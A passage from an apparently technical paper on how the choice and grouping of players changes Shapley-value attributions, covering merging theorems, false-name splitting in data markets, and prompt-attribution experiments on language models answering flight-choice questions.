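Aziz and Paterson (2009), in *False name manipulations in weighted voting games*, distinguish merging from *annexation*, in which one player takes over the weight of others. Merging is beneficial if the new bloc has more power than its members had in total, whereas annexation is beneficial if the bloc has more power than the annexing player had alone. The second condition is much easier to meet, and Aziz and colleagues report that annexation never reduces the annexing player's power under the Shapley–Shubik index. An auditor who finds that a phrase outscores its strongest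 word has made the annexation comparison. The auditor learns little from this about whether the words work together, because in a voting game almost any phrase would outscore its strongest word.

### Attribution shares can fall as well

Merging players affects an attribution share in two ways. Positive and negative scores that an auditor would otherwise count separately can cancel inside a merged player, which shrinks that player's absolute score. Merging also changes how interactions between the merged players and the rest are divided, which can raise or lower the share.

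Mohammadi constructs a hypothetical example in which the share falls. The player a is an attribute value, such as a price, and b and c are other words. Player a adds 1 to the score, b subtracts 1/3, and the three together subtract a further 1. Each player takes a third of that joint loss, so the Shapley values are 2/3 for a, −2/3 for b and −1/3 for c. Their absolute values sum to 5/3, so the share of a is 2/5.

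When b and c are pooled, two players divide the joint loss, so a falls to 1/2 and the pooled player gets −1/3 − 1/2 = −5/6. The share of a is now 1/2 out of 4/3, or 3/8, which is only 2.5 percentage points lower than before. The ranking changes more visibly, because a tied with b for first place before pooling and clearly trails the pooled player afterwards.

If the attributes did not interact with the other words, pooling the other words could never lower the attributes' share. The attributes would keep their scores, and the absolute value of the pooled score could not exceed the sum of the absolute scores it replaced. But in real prompts, prices do interact with the words around them, so pooling could lower the share. It raised the share on every flight question for which Mohammadi tried it, but auditors can't assume it will do the same on other prompts.

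### No Shapley rule is proof against splitting

In a market for training data, splitting a player can be a way to make money. Suppose a company pays each provider the Shapley value of its data, with the submitted accounts as players and the performance of the trained model as the score. A provider can open several accounts and divide its data among them. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, prove that no payment rule can have both of these properties across all finite games in which extra data never lowers the score:

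1. Every account receives exactly its Shapley value in the game that the submitted accounts form.
2. No provider can raise its total payment by replacing one account with several.

The proof needs only one counterexample. Take a rule with the first property and two providers, A and B, whose data is worth 1 together and nothing apart. The rule pays each of them 1/2. Now A divides its data between accounts A₁ and A₂ in such a way that the data is worth 1 only when A₁, A₂ and B are all present, and nothing otherwise. (A might own both halves of a set of translated sentences, for example.) The three accounts are interchangeable, so the rule pays each of them 1/3. A now collects 2/3, which is more than 1/2, so the rule lacks the second property. ∎

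The example uses only scores of 0 and 1, so the theorem also holds for games restricted to those scores.

The proof uses only two properties of the Shapley value, efficiency and symmetry, which are enough to force the payments of 1/2 and 1/3. Any other efficient and symmetric rule has the same problem, so an auditor can't avoid it by switching to one. The Banzhaf value avoids it in this example because it isn't efficient. A gets a total of 1/2 with one account, 1/2 with two and 3/8 with three, but after a split the payments to all players no longer add up to the value of the data. Aziz and Paterson show that if the Banzhaf values are rescaled to add up again, a player gains by splitting whenever every player is necessary.

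If n players are all necessary and one of them splits into k necessary pieces, its total credit goes from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1). Burnat and Davidson give the increase as a factor of nk/(n + k − 1). In a 49-word prompt where every word is necessary, splitting one word into three tokens gives it 2.9 times as much credit.

Real effects are likely to be smaller, because few tasks depend on every piece. Burnat and Davidson simulated a market with eight providers and a simple classifier. A provider that split its data among two, three or four accounts multiplied its payment by 1.37, 1.60 and 1.78 on average. The formula gives 1.78, 2.40 and 2.91 when all eight providers are necessary. A classifier can usually learn something without one provider's data, which would explain the difference. These experiments used datasets, not words, so the factors don't carry over to text, but the mechanism is the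 same.

The person who chooses the players may have an interest in the result, and can split a word into several players to increase its credit. This is like opening extra accounts to collect more payments. Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to compute the payments for clusters of related accounts, so somebody must first decide which accounts belong together.

### Do the fairness axioms already settle the matter?

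Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result holds for each set of players separately, so it doesn't show that the choice of players is harmless. In the fraud filter, the scores with k ahead of j have all four Shapley properties for four players, and the scores with j ahead of k have all four for three players, so the axioms give no reason to prefer either ranking. Some researchers still treat the choice as harmless because the axioms apply at every scale. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) notes that an analyst can "arbitrarily group a model's features at any scale", for example as words instead of tokens, and then relies on the uniqueness result.

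Basteck and Huettner (2023) raise a stronger objection in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, where they prove that the Shapley value does resist an important kind of manipulation. Their central condition, *reallocation-proofness*, requires that a group not gain by shifting credit among its members when the group's joint score and the amounts that outsiders add stay the same. A second condition requires that a group not gain when its joint score falls and nothing else changes. Except in two-player games, the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies both conditions and gives null players zero.

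They apply this to a pharmaceutical company whose model predicts a patient's health from treatments and from personal characteristics such as weight. The company wants the treatments to look important. Reallocation-proofness prevents it from raising the treatments' total score through feature engineering that only shifts explanatory worth from one treatment to another.

This follows from the interaction formula, because a reallocation of this kind changes only interactions wholly inside the group, and the group receives those in full however its members share them. But the theorem assumes a fixed set of players. Suppose the predicted benefit requires both a drug and a certain body weight. As two players, they get 1/2 each. If the company replaces the drug column with dose, timing and duration, and the benefit requires all three as well as the body weight, the treatment's total rises to 3/4.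 The total rises because the company has added players to an interaction between treatments and characteristics, not because credit has moved between existing treatments.

Basteck and Huettner show how much the scores depend on such crossing interactions. In an advertising example, search ads and emails jointly produce some sales, and their managers credit 12 points of these to emails alone. If the joint score of emails and display ads also rises by 12, the combined total of search and email stays the same. If it doesn't rise, search and email together gain 2 points at the expense of display ads, even though the players are the same.

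A stricter condition would also rule out this gain, but Basteck and Huettner prove that, again leaving aside games with two players, the only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies it is equal division of the total among all players. Equal division is useless in an audit because it gives every word the same score. It also lets a provider gain by splitting its account, since its share rises from 1/2 when it holds one of two accounts to 2/3 when it holds two of three.

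## When grouping does no harm

Grouping can harm an audit by giving a phrase a merged score that differs from the sum of its words' scores. It can also change the score of a word the auditor left ungrouped, or even that score's sign, and it can change an attribution share or the ranking. These harms occur under different conditions. In a model without interactions, for example, a phrase's merged score always equals the sum of its words' scores, but the ranking can still change.

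### When merging equals summing

In the gap formula, an interaction T contributes m(T) × [1/b(T) − |T ∩ G|/|T|] to the gap of a merged group G, where b(T) is the number of groups that T touches. If the bracket is zero for every interaction and every group it touches, merging and summing give the same group scores. Two conditions guarantee this:

- **No crossing.** Every interaction lies inside a single group. Then b(T) = 1 and |T ∩ G| = |T|, so the bracket is 1 − 1 = 0.
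- **Balance.** Every interaction that crosses groups has the same number of members, k, in each group it touches. Then |T| = k · b(T), so the bracket is 1/b(T) − k/(k · b(T)) = 0.

If a filter needs four words and the auditor merges them into two pairs, the grouping meets the second condition. Each pair gets 1/2 whether its words are scored together or scored separately and then added. If the auditor merges a single phrase and leaves all other words separate, balance only requires that no interaction contain two or more words of the phrase together with a word outside it.

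A game with at most pairwise interactions meets the balance condition under every partition, because the two members of a pair are either in the same group, so their interaction does not cross groups, or one in each of two groups.

Suppose a hotel review contains the phrase "clean but noisy". On their own, "clean" contributes 2, "but" 0 and "noisy" −3. The interaction is −1 between "clean" and "but", −2 between "but" and "noisy", and +2 between "clean" and "noisy". Each word gets half of each of its interactions, so the Shapley values are 2.5 for "clean", −1.5 for "but" and −3 for "noisy". Merged into one feature, "but noisy" contributes −5 alone and −4 when added to "clean", where it lowers the score from 2 to −2. Its Shapley value is the average of these contributions, −4.5, which equals the sum of the separate values for "but" and "noisy". The value for "clean" is still 2.5.

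A three-way interaction makes the summed and merged scores differ. If all three words together subtract a further 0.6, the scores of the phrase's words sum to −4.9, but the phrase's merged score is −4.8.

### How large the gap can get

When the auditor merges just two words, an interaction among t players that contains both has a bracket of 1/(t − 1) − 2/t = −(t − 2)/[t(t − 1)], whose absolute value is at most 1/6. The gap is therefore at most a sixth of the sum of the absolute values of all interactions that contain both words and at least one other. In a 49-word prompt, each pair of words belongs to 47 triples. If no interaction involves more than three words and no triple's interaction exceeds 0.01 in absolute value, merging the pair changes its total by less than 0.08.

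For larger groups, the effect of merging is easier to bound from the model's scores. Suppose every coalition's score is within ε of its score in a single purely pairwise game. Each marginal contribution, and therefore each Shapley value, then differs by at most 2ε between the two games, whether or not the players are merged. For a group of g words, the merged Shapley value is off by at most 2ε and the sum of the words' separate values by at most 2gε, so the gap between them is at most 2(g + 1)ε. Lin and colleagues use similar reasoning to bound how far attributions can move when one model replaces another.

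Game theorists have mostly studied whether merging raises or lowers a group's total. *On merge properties of the Shapley value*, by Derks and Tijs, examines when players benefit from merging. According to Flores and colleagues, Derks and Tijs found that merging a single group never lowers its total if every positive interaction either lies inside the group or contains at most one of its members. The spam filter violates this condition because its positive interaction contains "gift" and "card" from the group and "free" from outside it, and merging did lower the phrase's total.

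Flores and colleagues also report Segal's result that two players don't lose by merging if no outsider ever increases the extra amount they add together beyond what they add separately. The size of that extra amount doesn't matter. In a pairwise game, outsiders don't change it, so the pair neither gains nor loses.

### The exact condition for every partition

Pairwise interactions are sufficient for merging and summing to agree under every partition, but they aren't necessary. For a set of players S, define the *midpoint*

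M(S) = ½ [ v(S) + v(N) − v(N without S) ],

which is the average of what S adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes last. Merging and summing agree under every partition exactly when M(S) equals the sum of the Shapley values in S, for every S.

One direction is immediate, because M(S) is the merged score of S when the partition consists of S and everything else. For the other direction, take any order of the groups and its reverse. If the groups in T come before G in the first order, everything outside T and G comes before G in the reverse order. The average of G's two marginal contributions is then M(T ∪ G) − M(T). If midpoints are sums of Shapley values, this difference is the sum of the Shapley values in G. The same holds for every order, so it is also G's merged score. ∎

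A game can meet this condition without being pairwise. In one example, four players score 0 when at most two are present, 1 when three are present and 2 when all four are. This game has four three-way interactions of 1 and a four-way interaction of −2. Each player gets 1/2, and any merged group of k players gets k/2, which equals the sum of its members' separate values.

### groupShapley's equivalence theorem

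Jullum and colleagues start from the model and the data instead of the interactions. They divide the features into groups G₁, G₂ and so on, and state two conditions:

- **Condition 2.1 (partially additively separable).** The model has the form f(x) = Σ f_Gᵢ(x_Gᵢ), where x_Gᵢ contains the features in group Gᵢ and each f_Gᵢ is a real function of those features only.
- **Condition 2.2 (group independence).** All feature groups are independent, x_Gᵢ ⊥ x_Gⱼ for all i ≠ j, meaning that all the features in Gᵢ are independent of all the features in Gⱼ.

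They fill in absent features conditionally, so v(S) is the model's expected output given the explained input's values for the features in S. The term v_Gᵢ(S) is the same expectation for the part f_Gᵢ alone. They state in Theorem 2.2 that, under both conditions, the summed and merged scores of Gᵢ both equal v_Gᵢ(Gᵢ) − v_Gᵢ(∅).

The proof has three steps:

1. By Condition 2.1, v(S) is a sum of expectations, one for each group's part of the model. By Condition 2.2, features outside Gᵢ carry no information about x_Gᵢ, so the expectation for Gᵢ depends only on the members of S that belong to Gᵢ. No interaction therefore crosses groups.
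2. By linearity and the null player property, the Shapley values of the features in Gᵢ are those of the game v_Gᵢ alone. By efficiency, they add up to v_Gᵢ(Gᵢ) − v_Gᵢ(∅).
3. In the merged game, Gᵢ adds this same amount whichever groups are already present, so the amount is also its merged score. ∎

The first step needs a slightly stronger condition than the formula in Condition 2.2, which only requires each pair of groups to be independent. Let a, b and c be independent fair coin flips with values 0 or 1, let d be 1 when an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise, and let the model output d. Any two of the groups {a, b}, {c} and {d} are independent, but a, b and c together determine d. When d = 1, merging a and b doubles the score of c from 1/24 to 1/12. The theorem holds if each group is independent of all the others taken together, which is probably the intended condition.

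Group independence matters because conditional filling can create interactions that the model doesn't have. Suppose a model outputs a person's yearly income, which is 1 unit above average, and the table also contains monthly and weekly income, which the model ignores. Any one column reveals the other two, so every non-empty coalition scores 1, and each column gets 1/3. If the auditor merges the monthly and weekly columns, the merged group gets 1/2 instead of 2/3, and yearly income rises from 1/3 to 1/2, even though the model is additive. If the auditor instead fills in absent columns with fixed values, or with draws that ignore the present columns, yearly income gets 1 under every grouping, and Condition 2.1 is enough by itself. The same is true for prompts in which a fixed placeholder replaces each absent word.

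Jullum and colleagues tested violations of their conditions on simulated data with ten normally distributed features, divided into three or five groups. In a linear model with independent features, adding products of two features from different groups didn't increase the gap, as the pairwise result predicts. Stronger correlation between features increased it. With the correlation within groups fixed at 0.87, the gap stayed small as long as the correlation between groups was weak.

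Jullum and colleagues found a large gap even with independent features in a model with nonlinear terms such as ab + ab² + ba², where a and b belong to different groups. They attribute the gap to the nonlinear interactions. But each term involves only two features, so with independent features the game is pairwise however nonlinear the terms are, and exact scores would show no gap. The gap must come from the computation. They estimated each expectation from 1,000 random samples, and the resulting error may explain some of the gap.

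The paper acknowledges that its two conditions are "rarely met in practical situations". But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and in the simulations with products, merging features and summing their attributions can give the same result without them.

### Words that the auditor left alone

A separate word keeps its score if none of its interactions includes two words from the same merged phrase, because b(T) then equals |T|. In the fraud filter, "lottery" met this condition and "urgent" didn't. In a pairwise game, every separate word meets it, so grouping can never reverse the ranking of two separate words.

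Under a different condition, grouping can't reverse the sign of an attribution. If adding a word never lowers the model's score, whatever else is present, the word's Shapley value can't be negative however the other words are grouped, because grouping them only means averaging over fewer of the same contributions, none of which is negative. The same holds for a phrase if none of its words ever lowers the score. Flores and colleagues include a version of this result among the properties of their group score. The condition holds for a filter that counts suspicious words, but not for a sentiment model, where "not" raises some scores and lowers others.

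### Keeping first place

Grouping can change rankings even when features don't interact. Suppose three words have scores of 3, 2 and 2 in an additive game, where each word's contribution is the same whichever other words are present. The first word ranks highest. If the auditor merges the other two into a phrase, the phrase scores 4 and ranks first. Adding the two words' separate scores gives the same result.

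In an additive game, let a be player k's score, P the sum of the other players' positive scores, and Q the absolute value of the sum of their negative scores. Player k stays strictly first by absolute score under every grouping of the other players if and only if |a| is larger than both P and Q.

To prove this, note that the score of any group of other players is the sum of its members' scores, so it lies between −Q and P. If |a| exceeds both limits, no group can match it. If |a| is at most P, the auditor can merge all the players with positive scores into a group that ties with k or beats it. If |a| is at most Q, merging all the players with negative scores does the same. ∎

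The proof uses only the facts that a merged group's score is the sum of its members' scores and that k keeps its own score, so the result also holds in every pairwise game.

This condition is hard to meet. Whenever it holds, P + Q is less than 2|a|, so k must have more than a third of the total absolute score. For Muse Glimmer's answer to Mohammadi's flight question, the top word was the "B." at the end of the instruction, with −1.30 log-odds. The label "B:" had −0.95 and the word "or" had −0.72. Together they come to −1.67, so a group of just those two words would rank above "B."

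An auditor who merges only neighbouring words can use a weaker condition. In an additive or pairwise game, k stays first if its absolute score exceeds the absolute score of every unbroken run of words that doesn't contain k. Long runs still have an advantage when most scores have the same sign. Flores and colleagues prove that if extra players never lower the model's score, adding a member to a merged group never lowers the group's score either, so a phrase can rise in the ranking just because the auditor included more words in it.

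### Cancellation in shares

Even in an additive game, where features don't interact, cancellation inside a merged player can greatly change another player's attribution share. Suppose a price has a score of 2 and two other words have scores of +3 and −2.5. The price's share of the total absolute score is 2 out of 7.5, or 27%. If the auditor pools the other two words, they score 0.5 together, and the price's share rises to 2 out of 2.5, or 80%, although its own score is still 2.

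The same cancellation lowers the attribute share when it happens among the attributes. In the flight question, flight A's "$200" had a Shapley value of 0.19 for Muse Glimmer and its "5 hours" had −0.20, so they sum to −0.01 when grouped as one description. Flight B's two values, −0.03 and −0.37, sum to −0.40. Adding the values for each flight before taking absolute values would lower the attribute share from 11.2% to about 6%.

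A share stays the same under every partition that keeps attributes and other words apart if each merged group's score equals the sum of its members' scores and those members' scores don't have opposite signs. Pooling the other words can't lower the attributes' share if attributes and other words don't interact, or interact only in pairs, because each attribute then keeps its score. Mohammadi's example of a falling share depends on a three-way interaction.

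### Testing the conditions on a real model

The cheapest test of the pairwise condition uses scores that an audit may already contain. In a pairwise game, a word's Shapley value is the midpoint between its *alone effect*, the change when it is the only word added to the reference, and its left-out effect. Mohammadi publishes all three numbers for several words of the flight question. Muse Glimmer's results, in log-odds, fail the test clearly:

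| Word | Alone effect | Left-out effect | Midpoint | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "$200" | 0.25 | 1.88 | 1.1 | 0.19 |
| "$350" | −0.25 | 1.50 | 0.6 | −0.03 |
| "2 hours" | 0.06 | −2.31 | −1.1 | −0.37 |
| "or" | −0.12 | −3.06 | −1.6 | −0.72 |
| "B." | −4.94 | −2.00 | −3.5 | −1.30 |

The standard errors of the Shapley values are at most 0.05, so sampling error can't explain the differences. This game therefore has substantial interactions among three or more words, and some partition of the prompt must give merged scores that differ from the sums. "$350" also fails the sign condition, because it lowers the score when added alone and raises it when added last.

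Mohammadi's edit scores are much closer to the exact Shapley values. The players are ten wording and formatting edits, and each edit's midpoint is within 0.14 log-odds of its exact value. This is probably because every prompt in that game is a complete question, while the word game includes prompts that are mostly underscores. But the edits' Shapley values are small, at 0.34 or less, so an error of 0.14 could still change their order.

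A broader test adds the players in some order and then in the reverse order, and averages each player's two contributions. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove in *Shapley Values* that one such pair of orders gives the exact Shapley values if no interaction involves more than two players. This takes 98 prompts for 49 words. If a second pair of orders gives different averages, and the model's scores aren't noisy, some interaction involves more than two players.

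Mayer and Wüthrich propose a similar test with KernelSHAP, using coalitions and their complements. They write that the game is pairwise if every suitable choice of coalitions gives the same result. The four-player game above is a counterexample, since it would pass the test but has three-way and four-way interactions. An auditor needn't worry about this, because any game that passes for every choice also meets the midpoint condition, under which merging features gives the same attributions as summing their separate ones, for every partition.

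*PolySHAP* (2026) gives further reason to doubt that the pairwise condition holds. The method adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression. With enough samples, its estimates were better when it included three-way terms than when it stopped at pairwise terms. In a purely pairwise game, pairwise terms would already be enough.

An auditor can test for interactions that cross groups by adding the players in several random orders and summing the contributions within each group. Mayer and Wüthrich show that if no interaction crosses groups, these sums are the same in every order. One of their examples has a group of two players and a group of three. A single pair of orders gave estimates of −1.55, 1.48 and 0.34 for the three players, whose exact values were −1.11, 0.60 and 0.78. Both sets of numbers add up to 0.27, so the estimates got the group's total right even though they divided it incorrectly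 among the players.

These tests can refute a condition more easily than they can confirm it. A few orders cover only a tiny fraction of all coalitions, so an auditor who finds no violation in them still has to assume that the remaining coalitions behave alike. Group independence is harder to establish because it concerns the population the inputs come from, not the model. Someone who can only query the model can't test it, and someone with the data can find correlations between groups, but finding none doesn't prove independence. The conditions for keeping first place and for avoiding cancellation can be checked from the published word scores alone, provided that merging words gives the same result as summing their scores.

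### Negation, idioms and instructions

Simple negation does not distort group scores. "Not good" involves a two-word interaction, which divides equally under any partition. A longer phrase can distort them. Suppose "good" scores 2, "very good" scores 3, and both "not good" and "not very good" score −1, while "not" and "very" have no effect without "good". The three-way interaction is then −1, and merging "very good" lowers the score of "not" from −1.83 to −2. If the negation doesn't depend on words outside the phrase, merging all three words avoids this problem because no interaction crosses the phrase's boundary.

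Idioms are the best case for grouping, since their meaning depends on words that appear together. *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution* found that pairs of tokens from the same idiom interacted more strongly than other pairs in language models that predict the next token and, to a lesser degree, in those that fill in masked tokens. In the next-token models, interactions also tended to weaken with distance. These findings support keeping an idiom in one group and drawing boundaries between distant parts of a text. But distant tokens may still interact, and measuring pairs doesn't show whether a third token is involved.

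The conditions are least plausible for instructions. In the flight question, "or" has almost no effect alone, but removing it from the complete prompt changes the answer by about 3 log-odds. A price can sensibly affect the choice between "A" and "B" only if the input also includes the words that identify its flight and define the letters. Such an interaction involves words from both the flight descriptions and the instruction, so it crosses any partition that separates them, and it is balanced only by coincidence.

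## Evidence from language models: tokens, words and spans

Mohammadi measured the effect of grouping on real prompts by dividing the same questions into 49, then ten, then five players. The paper is intended for market researchers who use language models in place of human respondents. These researchers need the model's choice to depend on the products, not on how the question is written.

In the main example, Flight A costs $200 and takes 5 hours, Flight B costs $350 and takes 2 hours, and the model must answer with a single letter. Muse Glimmer chose Flight A with a probability of 0.438. When Mohammadi inserted four invisible characters after the question, the probability rose to 0.531, so the more likely answer changed. Adding five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing Flight A from 0.915 to 0.593. Word scores can't measure either effect, because the added characters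 aren't in the original prompt and so aren't players. But the scores can show how a model's answer to the original prompt divides between the products and everything else.

### The word scores

The flight template has four slots, two for prices and two for travel times. Filling them with $200 or $350 and with 2 or 5 hours gives 16 questions. In ten of them, one flight is better on at least one attribute and no worse on the other. In four, the two flights are identical, and only two questions require a trade-off between price and travel time. Mohammadi wrote 16 hotel questions and 16 smartphone questions in the same way and put all 48 to four models with public weights.

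For each prompt, Mohammadi estimated the word scores in log-odds from 1,000 random orders. Over the 16 flight questions, the median attribute share (the share of the two prices and two travel times) was 8.6% for Muse Glimmer, 19.1% for Qwen 3.8 27B, 26.3% for Gemma 4 12B and 37.7% for Gemma 4 31B. The highest median for any model and product was 40.1%, for Gemma 4 31B on smartphones.

A model can use the prices even when their share is low. In each of the ten questions with a clearly better flight, all four models gave that flight a probability above 0.9. The share measures how much of the difference in output between the complete question and a row of underscores is attributed to the prices, and much of that difference comes from words that make the text a question at all.

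### The same prompts with fewer players

Mohammadi tested other groupings on the flight questions with one model, Qwen 3.8 27B. The first grouping has ten spans. Each price is grouped with the words around it, as in "costs $200,", and each travel time is grouped with the words "with a total travel time of". The other six spans are the question, the route, the two option labels, the instruction and the line breaks. The second grouping keeps the four values as separate players and pools all the other words into a fifth.

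Both alternatives merge players without changing how the input is encoded. Each absent word is still replaced by its own underscore, so the complete prompt and the reference are the same in all three games. The smaller games have 1,024 and 32 coalitions, so their scores don't have the sampling error that the word scores have.

| Players | Median attribute share | Middle half of the 16 questions | Share if all players scored equally |
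|---|---|---|---|
| 49 words and line breaks | 19.1% | 14.6–24.5% | 8.2% |
| Ten spans | 40.8% | 35.8–44.1% | 40% |
| Four values and one pooled remainder | 64.7% | 53.9–71.9% | 80% |

Both coarser groupings raised the attributes' share on all 16 questions. Although the model's answers were the same throughout, an auditor who used 49 or ten players would report that most of the credit typically goes to something other than the attributes, and one who used five players would report the opposite. All three groupings support a weaker conclusion, at least for the typical question, that the other words receive a substantial part of the credit. They still received more than a third of it when they formed a single player.

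Comparison with the last column shows that the attributes' share of the total rose while their average score fell relative to the other players' scores. With 49 players, the median share is more than twice what four equal players would receive, so the average attribute value scores about 2.7 times as much as the average other word. With ten players, an average attribute span scores about the same as any other span. With five, an average value scores less than half as much as the pooled remainder. Mohammadi warns that the equal-score figure is arithmetic and not a benchmark. Still, a reader who sees only "64.7%" could easily take it for evidence that prices dominate.

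### Where the increase comes from

An attribute span gets credit for the neighbouring words as well as for the value itself. The attribute's share can also rise because contributions of opposite sign cancel inside merged players and because grouping changes how interactions are divided.

The reported shares for Qwen don't separate these effects. Separating them would require adding up the word scores within each span and computing the share from those sums. The rise from the word-score share to the summed-score share would come from neighbours and cancellation, and any remaining difference from the merged-score share would come from interactions and sampling error.

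Mohammadi does list all 49 word scores for Muse Glimmer's answer to the main flight question, so we can calculate the intermediate result for that answer. The table shows the sum of these rounded scores for each of the same ten spans, in log-odds towards "A".

| Span | Sum of word scores | Sum of absolute word scores |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | −1.39 | 2.85 |
| Label of flight B | −0.94 | 0.96 |
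| Question | −0.41 | 0.99 |
| Travel time of flight B | −0.37 | 0.71 |
| Travel time of flight A | −0.34 | 0.46 |
| Route | −0.32 | 0.32 |
| Line breaks | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Price of flight A | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Label of flight A | −0.09 | 0.15 |
| Price of flight B | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The four values alone have 11% of the total absolute score. Counting all the words in their spans as attributes raises the share to 21%. Adding the signed scores within each span, so that opposite signs cancel, raises it to 22%. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from the neighbouring words. Cancellation has little effect on the share because it removes about the same proportion of the credit from the attribute spans as from the others.

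The five-player grouping adds no neighbours to the attributes, so cancellation and interactions must account for the whole increase. In Muse Glimmer's prompt, the other 45 scores have a total absolute value of about 6.2 but sum to −3.0. Adding them together raises the attribute share from 11% to 21%.

Interactions probably matter more. In the five-player game, half of the orders add a price after the rest of the question, so the model can use the price. In the word game, orders usually add a price before many of the words that give it meaning.

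We can roughly estimate the size of this effect because a value's alone effect and its left-out effect are the same in both games. If the five-player game had only pairwise interactions, each value's score would be the average of these two effects. The score of "$200" would rise from 0.19 to about 1.07, and the total of the four values' absolute scores would rise from 0.79 to about 3.7. The pooled remainder would get about −3.1, so the attribute share would be 54%. The pairwise assumption is doubtful, since comparing two prices probably requires both of them and the instruction. Still, the estimate suggests that cancellation explains a minority of the increase for this prompt and interactions explain the rest.

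Merging may also have increased the scores of the four values in Qwen. If it had left them unchanged, the other words in a typical prompt would have had to lose 87% of their absolute credit to cancellation for the values' share to rise from 19.1% to 64.7%. In Muse Glimmer's prompt, the other words lose about half. Qwen's scores may cancel more completely, but that seems less likely than an increase in the values' scores.

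### What happens to the ranking

Mohammadi does not report a rank correlation between groupings, so the experiment shows how the share changes but not how the order changes. The summed scores for Muse Glimmer partly show the change in order, but only for one prompt and without the effect of interactions.

The top of the ranking is stable across words and spans. The two highest-scoring words are the "B." that ends the instruction and the "B:" that labels the second flight, and the two highest-scoring spans are the ones that contain them. An auditor using either grouping would conclude that the answer format had a large influence on this answer.

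The attributes are less stable. As single players, "5 hours" and "$200" are almost tied, with absolute scores of 0.20 and 0.19, and rank eighth and ninth of 49. As spans, the travel time scores 0.34 and ranks fifth of ten, while the price scores 0.20 and ranks eighth. The travel time's score rises because its span has eight players, compared with three for the price, and several of them also push slightly towards "B". If an auditor used the span scores to report that flight A's travel time mattered much more than its price, the difference would come mostly from words such as "with" and "time".

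The choice of column also changes the ranking. Mohammadi shows the credit for each part of the prompt as the sum of its words' absolute scores. By that measure, the question ranks just above the label of flight B. By the signed sum, it has less than half the label's score, because "prefer?" pushes towards "A" while most of the question's other words push towards "B". The instruction has about 41% of the total absolute score in this prompt, but half of that cancels in the signed sum. Across Muse Glimmer's 16 flight questions, the instruction's median share of the total absolute score was 40.1%.

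### Placeholders and score scales

Mohammadi also kept the 49 players and changed what replaces an absent word or how the score measures the answer. These tests, which do include rankings, all use Qwen and the 16 flight questions. Each row below compares the new word scores with the original ones, which gave a median attribute share of 19.1%.

| Change | Median attribute share | Players whose score keeps its sign | Median rank correlation |
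|---|---|---|---|
| Empty string instead of an underscore | 24.6% | 71% | 0.67 |
| Random tokens instead of an underscore, five draws | 19.4–23.3% | 71–75% | 0.58–0.65 |
| Probability of "A" instead of log-odds | 16.4% | 89% | 0.94 |
| Logarithm of that probability | 24.2% | 87% | 0.94 |

The share moves by at most 5.5 percentage points in any row, much less than the 21.7-point difference between 49 words and ten spans. Mohammadi concludes that the attributes' minority share doesn't depend on the underscore or on the log-odds scale, and these numbers support that for Qwen. But the ranking of players can be unstable even when the share is stable. When random tokens replace the underscores, more than a quarter of the players change sign, so an auditor who quoted individual words would often give a different explanation.

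The gap between 0.94 and the lower correlations probably exaggerates how much safer it is to change the scale than the placeholder. The score-scale comparisons reuse the same model outputs, so they share the same sampling error, whereas a new placeholder requires new prompts, which add noise. Qwen's scores are also the noisiest of the four models. Its score for an unchanged prompt could differ by up to 0.25 log-odds depending on which other prompts were in the same batch, while the other three models' scores did not vary this way. This variation alone can change the ranking of words with scores near zero.

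For the same flight questions and the same 49 players, the median rank correlation between two models' word scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.57, depending on the pair. Replacing the underscores with one set of random tokens changed Qwen's ranking about as much (correlation of 0.58) as replacing Qwen with Gemma 4 12B (0.57).

### Edits instead of words

In Mohammadi's edit game for flights, each of the eleven players is an edit to a complete question. Ten edits change only the wording or formatting, and the eleventh changes the price of flight A by $150. These edits form 2,048 combinations, so the Shapley values can be computed exactly.

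For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits' absolute scores added up to more than the price's absolute score on half of the flight questions. For the two Gemma models, the price's score was larger than the edits' total on three quarters of the questions. That total combines ten scores, and no single edit came close to the price. For Muse Glimmer, the price had a median absolute score of 1.51, and the largest median for any edit was 0.33. Mohammadi gives a hypothetical case in which the price scores 10 and each of ten edits scores 2, so the edits together get twice the price's credit although each gets only a fifth as much.

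Merging the ten edits into one player would test whether together they outweigh the price change, and the published numbers are enough to do this for Muse Glimmer's main flight question. At the original price, the scores of the ten edits sum to 0.50, so by efficiency the full set raises the log-odds by 0.50. The absolute values of the scores sum to 1.16, so more than half of this total cancels. The price change lowers the log-odds by 3.25 before the edits and by 2.50 after them. The edits therefore add 0.50 if they come before the price change and 1.25 if they come after it, which gives them a Shapley value of about 0.88. The price change gets about −2.88, so it clearly outweighs the edits.

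The separate edits still matter, because a researcher would rarely apply all ten at once, and somebody who wanted a particular result could choose only the edits that favor it. The absolute sum measures how much the wording choices move the answer separately, and the merged score measures their net effect together.

The edit scores agree with simpler measures of importance more closely than the word scores do, again probably because every prompt in the edit game is a complete question. For Muse Glimmer's flight questions, the median rank correlation between Shapley values and left-out effects was 0.73 for edits and 0.48 for words. With alone effects, the correlations were 0.81 for edits and 0.20 for words.

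Word scores were a poor guide to where the wording mattered most. Mohammadi ranked the edits by the total absolute score of the words each one touches, then compared this ranking with the edits' ranking in the edit game. The median rank correlations were 0.07 for Gemma 4 12B, 0.13 for Muse Glimmer, 0.17 for Qwen and 0.27 for Gemma 4 31B. Depending on the model, the correlation was positive on only 10 to 12 of the 16 questions.

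Word scores and the effects of edits can differ because the word game tests the prompt with and without each word, but never with a synonym. A question may make no sense without a certain word but work just as well with a synonym, in which case the word has a large score and the edit has no effect. A model can also react strongly to a synonym for a word that scored zero. The correlations are also noisy, since there are only ten edits to rank. Still, the result is a reason not to use word scores to decide which parts of a prompt are safe to rewrite.

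Changing a single player can also change the edit ranking. Mohammadi had Gemma 4 31B write an alternative set of edits, and after exclusions only one differed from the original set, with the instruction reading "Respond with a single" instead of "Reply with one". For Qwen, the median rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.76, and the price outweighed the edits on 10 questions instead of 8. Many of the edits have scores below Qwen's measurement noise, which may partly explain these differences.

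### Players of different sizes in one prompt

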